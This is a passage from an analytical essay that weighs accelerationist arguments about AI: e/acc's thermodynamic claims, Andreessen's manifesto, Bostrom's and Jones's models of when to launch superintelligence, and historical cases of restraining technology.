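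Noys admits that accelerationism attracts him, at least as an aesthetic, but thinks it fails as politics. One of his objections comes from the French debate that followed *Anti-Oedipus*. In 1974 Jean-François Lyotard replied that Deleuze and Guattari had not gone far enough, because they still imagined a desire outside capitalism that people could turn to. In 1976 Jean Baudrillard made a similar accusation against all three and claimed that only death offered a way out. Noys argues that by the end of the debate nobody could distinguish a radical strategy from capital's own. This is a serious problem for Williams and Srnicek, who want acceleration to lead somewhere other than capitalism, but not for Land, who says openly that the two are the same.

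Noys's objection about work is more damaging to Land. Lyotard claimed that English labourers enjoyed the destruction of their own bodies in mines and foundries. Noys thinks accelerationism relies on such fantasies, in which the misery of working under capitalism becomes an intense pleasure. Explaining a theory's appeal does not show that it is false, but Land says he has left the human point of view behind, and the thrill of the process is a human feeling. A theorist can also feel it more easily than someone the process has just put out of work.

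### The e/acc argument in six steps

Verdon and a co-author who posts as bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* on 10 July 2022. They wrote it quickly, in point form, and it covers a great deal of ground. Its main argument has six steps:

1. Matter driven by a source of energy tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy and turns more of it into entropy.
2. Living things do this especially well, and evolution is a special case of the same tendency.
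3. Intelligence is a faster form of the adaptation, because it finds new resources within a lifetime instead of over many generations.
4. Companies and states are larger organisms, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that directs resources to whatever helps civilisation grow.
5. Open competition with a lot of variation adapts better than central control.
6. People should therefore help the process along, which means serving growth in energy use and intelligence.

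Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do useful work. At constant temperature it equals the total energy minus temperature times entropy, which is roughly a measure of disorder. Petrol has a lot of free energy, and the warm exhaust gas left after an engine burns it has much less. Verdon and bayeslord describe the sixth step as following the "will of the universe". The step means climbing as fast as possible up the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use.

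### What Jeremy England's theory shows

The first step comes from Jeremy England, an American physicist who calls his idea dissipative adaptation. It starts from an exact result about small systems in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature $T$. Compare the probability that a process runs forwards with the probability that it runs backwards along the same path. If the forward process releases heat $Q$ into the surroundings, then

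$$\frac{P(\text{forwards})}{P(\text{backwards})} = e^{Q/kT}$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. A process that releases ten units of heat, counted in units of $kT$, is about 22,000 times more likely than its own reversal. For twenty units the ratio is nearly 500 million. Processes that release a lot of heat are therefore very hard to undo. If a driven system happens to rearrange itself while absorbing and releasing a burst of energy, it will probably not go back, and over time it may come to look well adapted to the force that drives it.

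Verdon and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy. The exponential is real, but it compares a process with its own reversal. The e/acc argument requires a comparison between a future that dissipates a lot of energy and one that dissipates less. England's equation for that comparison includes the work the system absorbs on the way, the energy of each final state, and how easily the system can reach it. The last two terms can outweigh the first. Library books would release a lot of energy if they burned, but they sit on the shelves for centuries because nothing supplies the heat to ignite them.

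In 2013 England also derived the minimum heat that a self-copying system, such as a bacterium, must release, given how fast it grows and how durable it is. But that minimum does not imply that such systems tend to release more.

Physicists have tested such ideas on small, simple systems, mostly simulated chemical networks and collections of particles. Some adjust until they absorb unusual amounts of energy, while others settle into states that the driving force hardly disturbs. In 2021 England and colleagues reported that small flapping robots tended to fall into the patterns of movement that jostled them least. The theory is a serious proposal about how lifelike order might arise in driven matter, but no one has derived from it that an economy must grow, or that a civilisation using more energy is more probable than one using less.

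### Energy, intelligence and markets

The second and third steps have some support. Per kilogram, a human body gives off several thousand times as much heat as the sun, and a modern city uses far more energy than a village. But a burning candle gives off nearly as much heat as a person at rest and weighs about a thousandth as much, so it ranks far above the person if dissipation is the standard.

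Verdon has a good answer to the candle objection. In the interview with Hsu, he asks how much energy a life form uses to maintain itself and how long it lasts. A candle uses none of its energy to stay a candle. He says he wants to maximise the "coherence time of civilization", so energy matters because a civilisation needs it to persist. This is a better theory than the one in the 2022 notes, but it weakens the case for speed, because using more energy does not always help something last. Bacteria have lasted more than three billion years on very little power, and a civilisation that used all the energy it could find might destroy itself in a nuclear war. If fast AI development makes civilisation less likely to last, Verdon's goal favours slowing down.

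Verdon would reply that standing still is fatal too, because the environment keeps changing. His example is an asteroid that an advanced civilisation could deflect and a stagnant one could not. This is a fair argument against stagnating forever, but it has almost no force against a ten-year delay. Impacts like the one that killed the dinosaurs come roughly once in a hundred million years, so the chance of one in any given decade is about one in ten million.

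More intelligence also doesn't always require more energy. Verdon points out that very clever people run on 20 watts, while he guesses that Anthropic's Mythos model needs something like a megawatt. His own company designs chips that he hopes will yield 10,000 times more intelligence per watt. He now describes the goal as total intelligence, meaning civilisation's power supply multiplied by its intelligence per watt, and calls this "the ultimate good". On that view, if two computers do the same thinking and one of them wastes half its power, the efficient one is at least as good. By the standard in the 2022 notes, the wasteful one would be better, because it turns more free energy into entropy. Verdon's revision is sensible, but physics no longer supports his goal directly, because there is a physical law about entropy but none about intelligence per watt.

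In the fourth step, Verdon and bayeslord say that markets send resources to whatever has "utility" for civilisation. Market prices do collect a great deal of scattered information, and planners have often done worse. But markets respond to what people will pay for, which isn't always what helps a civilisation last. Verdon's criticism of effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers, provides an example. He says their concern with pleasure and pain leads to slot machines and TikTok "brain rot", but companies competing for customers built both. If these are dead ends for a civilisation, competition can lead to them too.

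For the fifth step, Verdon and bayeslord cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises the average fitness of a population in proportion to the variance in fitness. Suppose half a population leaves 1 offspring each and half leaves 1.2. The average is 1.1 and the variance is 0.01. In the next generation the fitter type makes up 54.5% of the population, and the average rises by 0.01 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.009. If everyone had left 1.1 offspring, the average would not have risen. Verdon therefore concludes that regulators who suppress variation slow everything down.

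The example works because the less fit half can dwindle without harming the rest. The same is true of restaurants, since one that serves bad food closes and the others carry on. It would not be true of an experiment that could kill everyone. Hsu, who largely agrees with Verdon, suggested to him that people worried about AI would accept as much variance as they could get if the risk of disaster for humans stayed as low as possible. Verdon answered that this trade is impossible because disruptive inventions also come from the extreme ends of the distribution. He is right that nobody can sort every good surprise from every bad one beforehand, but people often do prevent disasters while keeping a technology's benefits. A fuse, for example, can stop a house from burning down without limiting what anyone can invent with electricity. Whether similar safeguards would work for AI is a practical question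 that Fisher's theorem does not help answer.

### From what happens to what ought to happen

Even if the first five steps were true, the sixth would not follow. David Hume observed in 1739 that people move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining how. Nobody can work out what to do from facts about what the universe tends to do without also assuming some value. A reader who commented on the 2022 notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the "will of the universe" is to recycle her nutrients. By the standard of the first two steps, the tumour is more successful than the tissue around it, because it captures more energy and replicates faster, but people still want it removed.

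The second law of thermodynamics also holds without anyone's help, and regulating AI cannot break it. Sunlight ends up as lukewarm heat whether it falls on dark rock or on a solar panel that powers a data centre.

Verdon's best reply is that "Accelerate or die", as he puts it to Hsu, can be read as a conditional. If people want themselves and their ideas to last, they should accelerate, because those who do will outcompete those who don't. This avoids Hume's objection because the value comes from what people already want, not from physics. The argument then depends on whether only accelerators last, and whether what lasts is what people wanted to save.

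Verdon's claim that accelerationism gives a person a "literal evolutionary advantage" isn't generally true. Hsu jokes that dissenters can join the Amish, who avoid much modern technology but whose population doubles about every twenty years. They are passing on their genes far more successfully than San Francisco's technology founders. Verdon also counts ideas, which the founders spread more successfully. The Amish also live under the protection of a technologically advanced state, so their success doesn't show that a whole country could safely fall behind its rivals. Verdon's claim is much more plausible for armies and companies in direct competition than for ways of life.

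Verdon acknowledges a trade-off in what gets saved. He says humans who stay as they are will slowly become unfit and die out, while those who change fast enough to survive will no longer resemble what they were. Accelerating may therefore not help someone who wants *humans* to last. The conditional works for people who want intelligence of some kind to last, but most people want something more specific.

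Verdon also argues that physics offers the only unbiased starting point for ethics. He says suffering is "not even an objective thing" from a physical standpoint. In his view, pain is the body's rough estimate that its survival is in danger, so it would be better to measure survival directly. That may well be why pain evolved, but it doesn't explain why pain matters. A migraine rarely threatens anyone's life, so on Verdon's account it is merely a false alarm, but people with migraines still want the pain to stop. His standard would also exclude the goodness of persistence, since the equations of physics don't contain that any more than they contain suffering.

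Verdon does not keep to this standard himself. He objects to a regime run by AI's critics because it would cause "a lot of suffering" and oppression, and he says he would rather die than let a world government use a single AI to control everyone. But a stable tyranny might last a very long time, and someone who cared only about persistence would have to count that in its favour. Verdon's political argument, that control over AI should not be concentrated in a few hands, is more persuasive than his physics. It does not depend on the physics, since it rests on ordinary concern for freedom and suffering.

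### Whether humans survive, and whether it matters

Land and Verdon agree that intelligence need not stay human, but they expect different futures for humans. Land expects humans to disappear and wants nothing on their behalf. Verdon told Hsu that he expects many kinds of beings to coexist, including genetically altered people, people merged with machines and wholly artificial minds. He hopes for "a symbiotic outcome" and thinks AI could greatly lengthen human lives. He says he would upload his own mind but does not need to live forever. He wants humans to benefit, but his theory does not require it. If humans died out while intelligence and energy use kept growing, the total he calls the ultimate good would still rise.

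Verdon compares people who call this view insufficiently human-centred to those who shouted at Galileo. The comparison doesn't really work, because Galileo corrected a mistake about where the Earth is without making humans less important. Similarly, someone could accept that machines may come to matter morally and still think that humans matter as much as ever. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) takes roughly this approach to Land. It grants that humanism faces a "Copernican crisis" and looks for a moral outlook that keeps human agency.

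Defenders of e/acc object to the charge that its founders would accept a murderous AI. According to *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, Verdon thinks AI would not turn murderous, because a world with less consciousness would be less valuable than one with more. That is a reason to hope it won't happen rather than to expect that it won't. A world of many conscious machines and no people could also contain more consciousness than the present one.

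In their 2022 notes, Verdon and bayeslord suppose that consciousness appears naturally once intelligence reaches a certain scale, and that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones, so there is no need to worry about building them. They give no evidence for either claim, and competition does not obviously reward consciousness, since a company choosing between two systems would look at price and performance. If they are wrong, energy use and intelligence could keep growing after no one was left to experience anything. Land could accept that result, but it would defeat Verdon and bayeslord's aim of carrying "the light of consciousness" to the stars.

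## The moral cost of delay

Someone can reject everything that Land and Verdon say about capital and entropy and still want AI to advance as fast as possible, because people are dying of diseases that better AI might cure. This argument depends only on the ordinary belief that it is bad when people die, not on a theory about where the universe is heading.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) weighs the dangers of AI against the roughly 170,000 deaths that occur every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence would lead to cures for most causes of death, and a government's one-year delay made those cures arrive a year later, most of the people who died in that extra year would die because of the delay. Medical progress may not follow AI progress this closely, because clinical trials and hospitals move at their own pace. But anyone who wants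 to slow AI should be able to explain why the delay is worth some deaths.

### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen (2023) argues in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls deaths that an unbuilt AI would have prevented "a form of murder". His examples of what AI could fix include car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war.

The rest of the manifesto explains why Andreessen expects so much. He says economies can grow only through more people, more natural resources or better technology. Birth rates are falling and resources are limited, so he concludes that only technology can keep growth going. He trusts free markets to direct it, and he wants to make intelligence and energy so cheap that physical goods cost as little as pencils. To show that the public would benefit, he cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors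 keep only about 2% of the value they create. He also lists enemies, which he says are bad ideas, not bad people. They include the precautionary principle, "tech ethics" and "existential risk", the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential.

His best historical example is nuclear power. He blames the precautionary principle for stopping most of the reactors America once planned. Coal kills hundreds of times more people than nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, so many people died because countries kept burning coal out of fear of reactors, and few people noticed. But people can survive a reactor accident and build the next reactor differently, while nobody would be left to learn from the mistake if an AI killed everyone.

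"Murder" is also the wrong word. A regulator who holds back a new drug for a year of trials has not murdered the patients who die in the meantime, even if the drug turns out to work. The regulator didn't know it would work and was trying to protect other patients. If causing deaths through caution were murder, causing them through haste would be too. Fortune (2023) raised a similar objection, asking about the lives that AI could end. It also asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow down AI in medicine. That question is less effective now, because proposed limits on the most capable general-purpose models would also delay their medical uses.

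Andreessen gives no estimate of how many people haste might kill, so his argument can't show that the fastest course saves the most lives.

### If future people count

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) starts from a far greater loss from delay than Andreessen does. The local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10 trillion stars. If an advanced civilisation could support 10 billion people around each one, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than 10 trillion possible lives. Bostrom nevertheless argues against the greatest possible speed, even though a loss this large seems to favour it.

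Bostrom's reason is that a delay loses only the beginning of a very long future, while extinction loses all of it. Suppose that future would last a billion years, each equally good. A one-year delay would lose a billionth of the total. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would gain a hundredth of the total, as much as a delay of 10 million years would lose. Galaxies last for several billion years, so Bostrom puts the figure at over 10 million. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year pause in AI development would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than one in a hundred million.

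This conclusion follows for a total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of welfare and counts people not yet born. It is also a problem for Andreessen, who calls the planet "dramatically underpopulated", hopes for 50 billion people or more, and wants them to settle other planets. If those future people are a reason to develop technology, they are also a reason to avoid extinction, and by Bostrom's arithmetic a much stronger one. Andreessen can reply that the risk from AI is negligible, but he then has to defend that claim separately, because the number of people who die each day is not evidence for it.

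The person-affecting view gives a different result. It counts only effects on people who exist, or will exist whatever we choose, so it leaves out the billions who might have lived around other stars. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone with this view should care a lot about speed, because people alive today must survive long enough to benefit. They would have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. His 2026 paper quantifies that balance.

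### Where the figure of 97% comes from

Bostrom argues that building superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for a fatal disease than playing Russian roulette, because a patient who declines the surgery still dies of the disease.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Let $L_0$ be the average number of years people have left without superintelligence, $L_1$ the number they would have if it went well, and $x$ the probability that it kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

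$$(1-x)L_1 > L_0, \quad\text{so}\quad x < 1-\frac{L_0}{L_1}$$

Bostrom sets $L_0$ at 40 years, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. For $L_1$ he assumes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Between 0.05% and 0.08% of healthy people that age die each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. If people died at a rate of 0.07% a year forever, they would live for about 1,400 years on average. The limit is therefore

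$$1-\frac{40}{1400} \approx 0.97$$

Even a 90% chance of extinction passes this test, because a tenth of 1,400 years is 140 years, which is more than 40.

Nearly all of this result comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be $1 - 40/60$, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life now, it would be 67%. Bostrom has told critics that reading the 97% as an acceptable level of risk would be highly misleading. The model also allows only two choices, and hardly anyone defends one of them, never building superintelligence. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban with no end date, seem to favour building it eventually, so a more useful question is how long to wait.

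### A year's deaths against a year's safety work

Suppose that launching superintelligence today would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that each year of safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk, so that the risk after one year is 18%. In Bostrom's model, everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying in any year, so 97.5% of people survive a one-year wait. If the launch happens now, each person has an 80% chance of reaching the long life that superintelligence would make possible. If it happens in a year, the chance is 97.5% × 82%, which is also about 80%. The lives saved by the extra safety research almost exactly offset the lives lost because of the delay.

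In general, the model favours launching once the risk has fallen to

$$p^* = \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

where $m_0$ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), $m_1$ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1400), and $r$ is the rate at which the risk shrinks. When the risk falls by a tenth each year, $r$ is about 0.105 and $p^*$ is 19%. A risk of 20% takes about eight months to fall that far. The formula gives these waits for other cases:

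| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | launch now | launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | launch now | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The wait before launch is longest when safety research moves at a moderate speed. If research is fast, the risk is soon low enough to launch. If it is very slow, waiting brings too little benefit to make up for the people who die in the meantime. Very slow safety research therefore becomes a reason to launch sooner despite the risk, which is hard to accept. For example, with a 50% risk that falls by only 1% a year, the formula favours an immediate launch.

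The model also overstates the harm of short delays. At a constant death rate of 2.5%, about 205 million of the world's 8.2 billion people would die next year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million, or 0.76%. Most people alive today are young and will not die for decades. At the real death rate, someone who waits a year in the first example has an 81.4% chance of reaching the long life (99.24% × 82%). Waiting is then better than launching immediately by 1.4 percentage points, or more than 100 million people on average. The best wait becomes nine or ten years instead of eight months. The constant rate distorts the result less over several decades, because today's young people grow old. But for moderate risks, the case for launching within months depends heavily on this simplification.

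Bostrom then adds considerations that the simplest version leaves out. The table below adds them one at a time, using his formulas and his constant death rate, for a risk that falls by 10% a year.

| Assumption | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Each year counts 3% less than the one before | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
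| Life after launch is also twice as good | launch now | 6.7 years |
| Extra years also have diminishing value | about 1 year | 8.4 years |

Discounting favours waiting here because it reduces the value of the distant centuries people could gain but hardly changes the value of the next few years, which they could lose. A better life after launch favours hurrying. But with the same discount rate, even an infinitely good future would not justify an immediate launch if the risk were above 34%, because people who wait can still reach that future with better odds.

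Diminishing value means the first extra decade of life matters more than the hundredth. Bostrom uses estimates from health economics, which imply that doubling someone's discounted lifetime makes it about 1.7 times as valuable. A person who values life this way would refuse a coin flip between doubling their discounted lifetime and getting nothing. He finds that diminishing value lengthens the waits somewhat but does not change the overall pattern of results.

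An 85-year-old with heart failure will probably not live through a nine-year delay, but a healthy student almost certainly will. Bostrom points out that if policy gives extra weight to people who are worse off, as many philosophers think it should, the best launch date moves earlier. The old and sick have less to lose from an early launch and are unlikely to live until a safer one.

Someone could object that an 85-year-old has already had a full life. On that view, the young would be the worse-off group, which would favour longer waits. Bostrom replies that extra years in old age seem less valuable mainly because of illness and loneliness, which successful superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

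### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The models so far treat safety research as equally productive at every stage. Bostrom thinks it will go fastest just after someone has built a system capable of superintelligence but before anyone deploys it widely. Researchers could then study the real system instead of guessing about it from weaker ones, and they could use it to help with the work. After a year or so they would have solved the easier problems, and progress would slow. Bostrom sums up the resulting strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When the models include these changes in pace, the best plan is often to pause for months or a few years at that late stage, and in some cases to speed up development beforehand to reach it sooner.

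He also models what people could learn from tests. In this version, nobody knows at first how dangerous the system is, and seven levels of risk from 1% to 99% are equally likely, so the average is 50%. Researchers test the system each time they have cut the risk by a fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the current risk. At the first test the average risk is 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%. The best plan is therefore to launch early after repeated passes and wait longer after failures.

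Accelerationists want a finished system in use as soon as possible, while Bostrom would often hold it back. His advice requires someone to be able to pause, but he notes that the leading companies are only a few months apart, so one that paused alone would soon lose its lead. If everyone followed his advice to move quickly and nobody followed his advice to pause, people would reach the dangerous stage earlier and skip the most useful safety work. The plan also assumes that researchers can keep such a system under control while they examine it.

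The paper doesn't endorse a policy. Bostrom writes that nobody can simply choose when superintelligence arrives, and he lists ways a pause could go wrong. It could come too early and discredit later warnings, push the work into secret military programmes, or become permanent. He doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are.

### How much risk is wealth worth?

Andreessen promises abundance as well as cures. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones compares the two and finds that abundance justifies much less risk than cures do. His calculation starts from the value American policy puts on a year of life, about six times what an average person consumes in a year.

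Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year, each year of using it has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and people value their lives at six years' consumption. The expected loss is then 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so people should keep using it. If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12% and they should stop at once. Even at a 1% risk, they should eventually stop, because as people get richer, they value their lives more relative to extra consumption.

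In Jones's model, how long people should use the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as they get richer. If every doubling of income is equally valuable, they should use it for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra money loses its value faster, as economists commonly assume, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. In the second case, a year of life at today's consumption is worth 6 on Jones's scale, and no amount of wealth can raise that above 7.

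Jones then treats extinction as a one-off risk at the moment people adopt the AI, and asks how large it could be before they should refuse. If extra money loses value at the faster rate, the limit is about 5% when AI brings 10% growth and 7% when it brings infinite wealth. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years instead of 100, the limit under 10% growth rises to 29%. Longer life can be weighed directly against the risk of death, and it doesn't lose value the way extra money does. The moral case for taking large risks with AI therefore depends mostly on medical gains. Someone who expects superintelligence to make everyone rich but doubts that it would greatly lengthen lives should accept only a small chance of disaster.

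One of Jones's results seems to contradict Bostrom's 2003 paper. If people give more weight to the distant future and AI halves the death rate, the limit rises above 90%, because Jones also counts all the extra years that future generations would live. But his model compares using AI now with never using it. If people can wait and have the same medicine later, future generations lose very little from a delay, and Bostrom's argument for safety applies again. Jones acknowledges that he leaves out the option of waiting for the risk to fall. Houlden (2024) adds that option in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension* and, after correcting an error in the code, finds that some delay is best in certain cases.

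In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applies the same reasoning to safety budgets. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI is justified even without counting benefits to future generations. He doesn't know how effective the spending would be, and finds it isn't worthwhile if the risk is low and the spending would reduce it very little.

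Spending on safety research could also bring the cures sooner. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the wait is 8.8 years and the risk at launch is 32%. If better funding made the risk fall by 50% a year, the wait would be 3.9 years and the risk at launch 3.4%. An accelerationist who is mainly worried about people dying now should therefore want much more safety research.

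### Who would live longer

The 97% figure depends on everyone getting the long life. If only a tenth of people could afford it and the rest lived as long as they do now, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the limit would fall to 77%. If only one in a hundred could afford it, the limit would be 25%. These averages hide the main problem, which is that people who never get the treatment face the same chance of extinction as those who do, but gain no extra years. On this measure, any risk makes them worse off.

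Bostrom leaves who benefits most outside the scope of his paper. An optimist can answer that new medicines usually become cheap eventually, which is consistent with Andreessen's figure from Nordhaus. But that figure is an average over past inventions, and people who die before the price falls don't benefit. Unequal access also weakens the argument about priority for the worse off, because poor people can have the most to gain from a treatment and the least chance of getting it.

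People might also live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom considers a case in which everyone becomes confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. Fewer people would then die during a 50-year wait for superintelligence than would die during a ten-year wait now, and a long delay might make sense. Critics complained that he gives no probability for such a breakthrough and doesn't mention cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. He answered that progress against ageing has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics, though he agreed that success with either would favour later dates for superintelligence. His reply is reasonable, but it means that the harm done by delay depends on an uncertain forecast about the rest of medicine. Less capable AI might also help with that medicine.

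The models also treat death as the worst possible outcome. If superintelligence left people alive but under permanent tyranny, a long life could be worse than a short one. Including that possibility would lower the acceptable risk, but nobody has a good way to estimate by how much.

### Humanity's future and consent

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds Bostrom's paper reckless. He objects that it counts only how long and how well existing people live, and leaves out their concern for what happens after they die. He thinks most ordinary people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but it is easy to believe.

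In reply to similar complaints, Bostrom has said that voters and governments spend far more on people alive now than on the distant future. They do, but people can care less about future generations and still care whether there are any. One reader of the paper supposed that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, even this modest concern for humanity's future lengthens the wait in the simplest timing model from about nine years to about 20, and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to 6%.

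The same reader imagined a plan that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. In the simplest model, this is exactly as good as a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone. The plan would horrify most people, yet anyone who wants humanity to continue should prefer it to the gamble, because about 250 million people would survive. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may be worse than allowing a dangerous technology to go ahead, and that the plan would treat people very unequally. Both points are sensible, but neither makes extinction more acceptable. Jones's model similarly treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equal to a 10% chance that everyone dies, and he concedes that many people feel the two are different.

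Häggström also accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. He says Bostrom can answer objections to the conclusions by replying that he was only calculating what one moral view implies. The accusation is partly unfair, since the paper's title refers to "Existing People" and the abstract states the person-affecting view before any results. Bostrom has also said that he doesn't regard that view as the whole of morality, and that it can help to study one part at a time. But people will repeat the surgery comparison without its conditions, and Bostrom has published only the half of the analysis that favours speed, leaving the rest for later work that he says may never appear.

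Häggström's main complaint is that the paper never mentions consent. He grants that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. An accelerationist can reply that nobody asks the dying to consent to a delay either. This is a real difficulty, because a majority in good health could vote for a delay that most of the very old would not survive. But the comparison with surgery favours Häggström. A surgeon who thinks an operation would help still has to ask the patient, and if the patient refuses and dies, the surgeon has done nothing wrong. With superintelligence, a few companies would be making the decision for eight billion people, most of whom have never heard the odds.

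## The claim that AI progress cannot be slowed

Asking people for their consent makes sense only if a refusal would change something. Many accelerationists say it would not. Determinists think inventions arrive when the world is ready for them, whatever anyone decides. Others expect a rival, usually China, to overtake anyone who slows down. Some accelerationists think people could slow AI but would regret it, because a pause would end the investment boom or let computing power build up and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities later.

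### Do inventions arrive on schedule?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which reaches the bottom even if people put barriers in its way. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends with a job advertisement. Erdil expects a longer wait than Kokotajlo does, so a person can believe AI is inevitable without expecting it soon.

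Their main evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later.

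Simultaneous invention is good evidence that individual inventors matter less than people think. If Bell had given up, Gray would have had a telephone. But nobody was trying to stop either of them. Their case shows what happens when one person drops out and everyone else carries on, while a law would apply to every company in a country at once. A frontier AI model is also harder to reproduce independently than a telephone, since training one takes a huge number of specialised chips.

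Barnett and colleagues also point out that the Aztecs, cut off from Europe for over 10,000 years, had irrigation, street grids, currency and a standing army when the Spanish arrived. But the Aztecs had no iron tools, which people in the Near East had been making for about 2,500 years, and Mesoamericans put wheels on small clay figures without ever building carts. Even if every society develops the same technologies in the same order, one can be thousands of years behind another, which is far longer than the ten-year delay someone might want for safety research.

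Valuable inventions can also sit unused for a long time when nobody is holding them back. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Technology can also develop along more than one path. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* says that electric refrigerators beat gas ones because of the power companies' influence, not because electricity was better.

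Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology, and deny only that they can give up a very useful one permanently. That concession is enough to settle the argument about pace. Grace describes a habit of treating any temporary delay as no delay at all, and determinism about AI often depends on it. The founders of Mechanize don't really have this habit, because they want to speed up automation and must therefore think its date can change. Their case for speeding it up rests on medical cures and abundance, which people have to weigh against the risks. Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, reads the essay as saying that people who can't stop automation might as well join in. He thinks society can still choose which technologies to develop first.

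Believing that AI progress is inevitable can also help make it so. Fisher and Severini distinguish people who think AI will certainly transform society from those who think it probably will, and find that both groups draw on older ideas about the singularity. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) rejects Kurzweil's reasoning and relies on surveys of experts instead. But only 31% of the experts replied to the more recent survey, and those who thought the question silly probably didn't reply. The pollsters had also recruited about two-thirds of the respondents at their own conferences.

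If executives believe that someone will soon build superintelligence whatever they do, they will think they can influence only who builds it first. They will then spend more to be first, which makes it arrive sooner. Fisher and Severini analyse arguments rather than budgets, so they can't estimate how large this effect is. Recent progress in AI has strengthened the forecast that AI will transform society, but it doesn't show that nobody could have slowed that progress.

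### Technologies that people held back

A better test is what happened when people did try to restrain a technology.

| Technology | What people did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists suspended some experiments in 1974 and agreed on safety rules in 1975 | A short delay. By 1978 a company had bacteria making human insulin |
| Human cloning | Dozens of countries banned it after the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996 | Stopped so far, with little money to be made |
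| Nuclear power | Regulators tightened rules and campaigners fought new reactors | Slowed in some countries and not others, partly because of cost |
| Supersonic passenger flight | The United States cut off funding in 1971 and banned flights over land in 1973 | Concorde flew until 2003, but the business was mostly unprofitable |

Supersonic flight is the weakest of these precedents. Concorde burned a great deal of fuel to carry about a hundred passengers, and only two airlines bought it. The ban made matters worse by closing routes across America, but airlines could still fly Concorde over the Atlantic, and they eventually stopped doing that too.

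Nuclear power is mixed evidence that a technology can be slowed. American utilities were already cancelling reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, because costs had risen and demand for electricity had grown less than they expected. Meanwhile, France built more than fifty. Barnett and colleagues also make the fair point that giving up reactors is easy when coal and gas can replace them. AI may have no such substitute.

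People who claim that AI progress cannot be slowed admit that human cloning is a real case of restraint. They reply that a cloned child takes a generation to grow up, so no country has lost much by waiting. That is fair, but a related case counts against the common assumption that China would not show restraint. When a Chinese scientist edited the genes of human embryos and babies were born from them, China sent him to prison. Grace notes that very different countries have reached similar rules about altering humans without explicitly coordinating.

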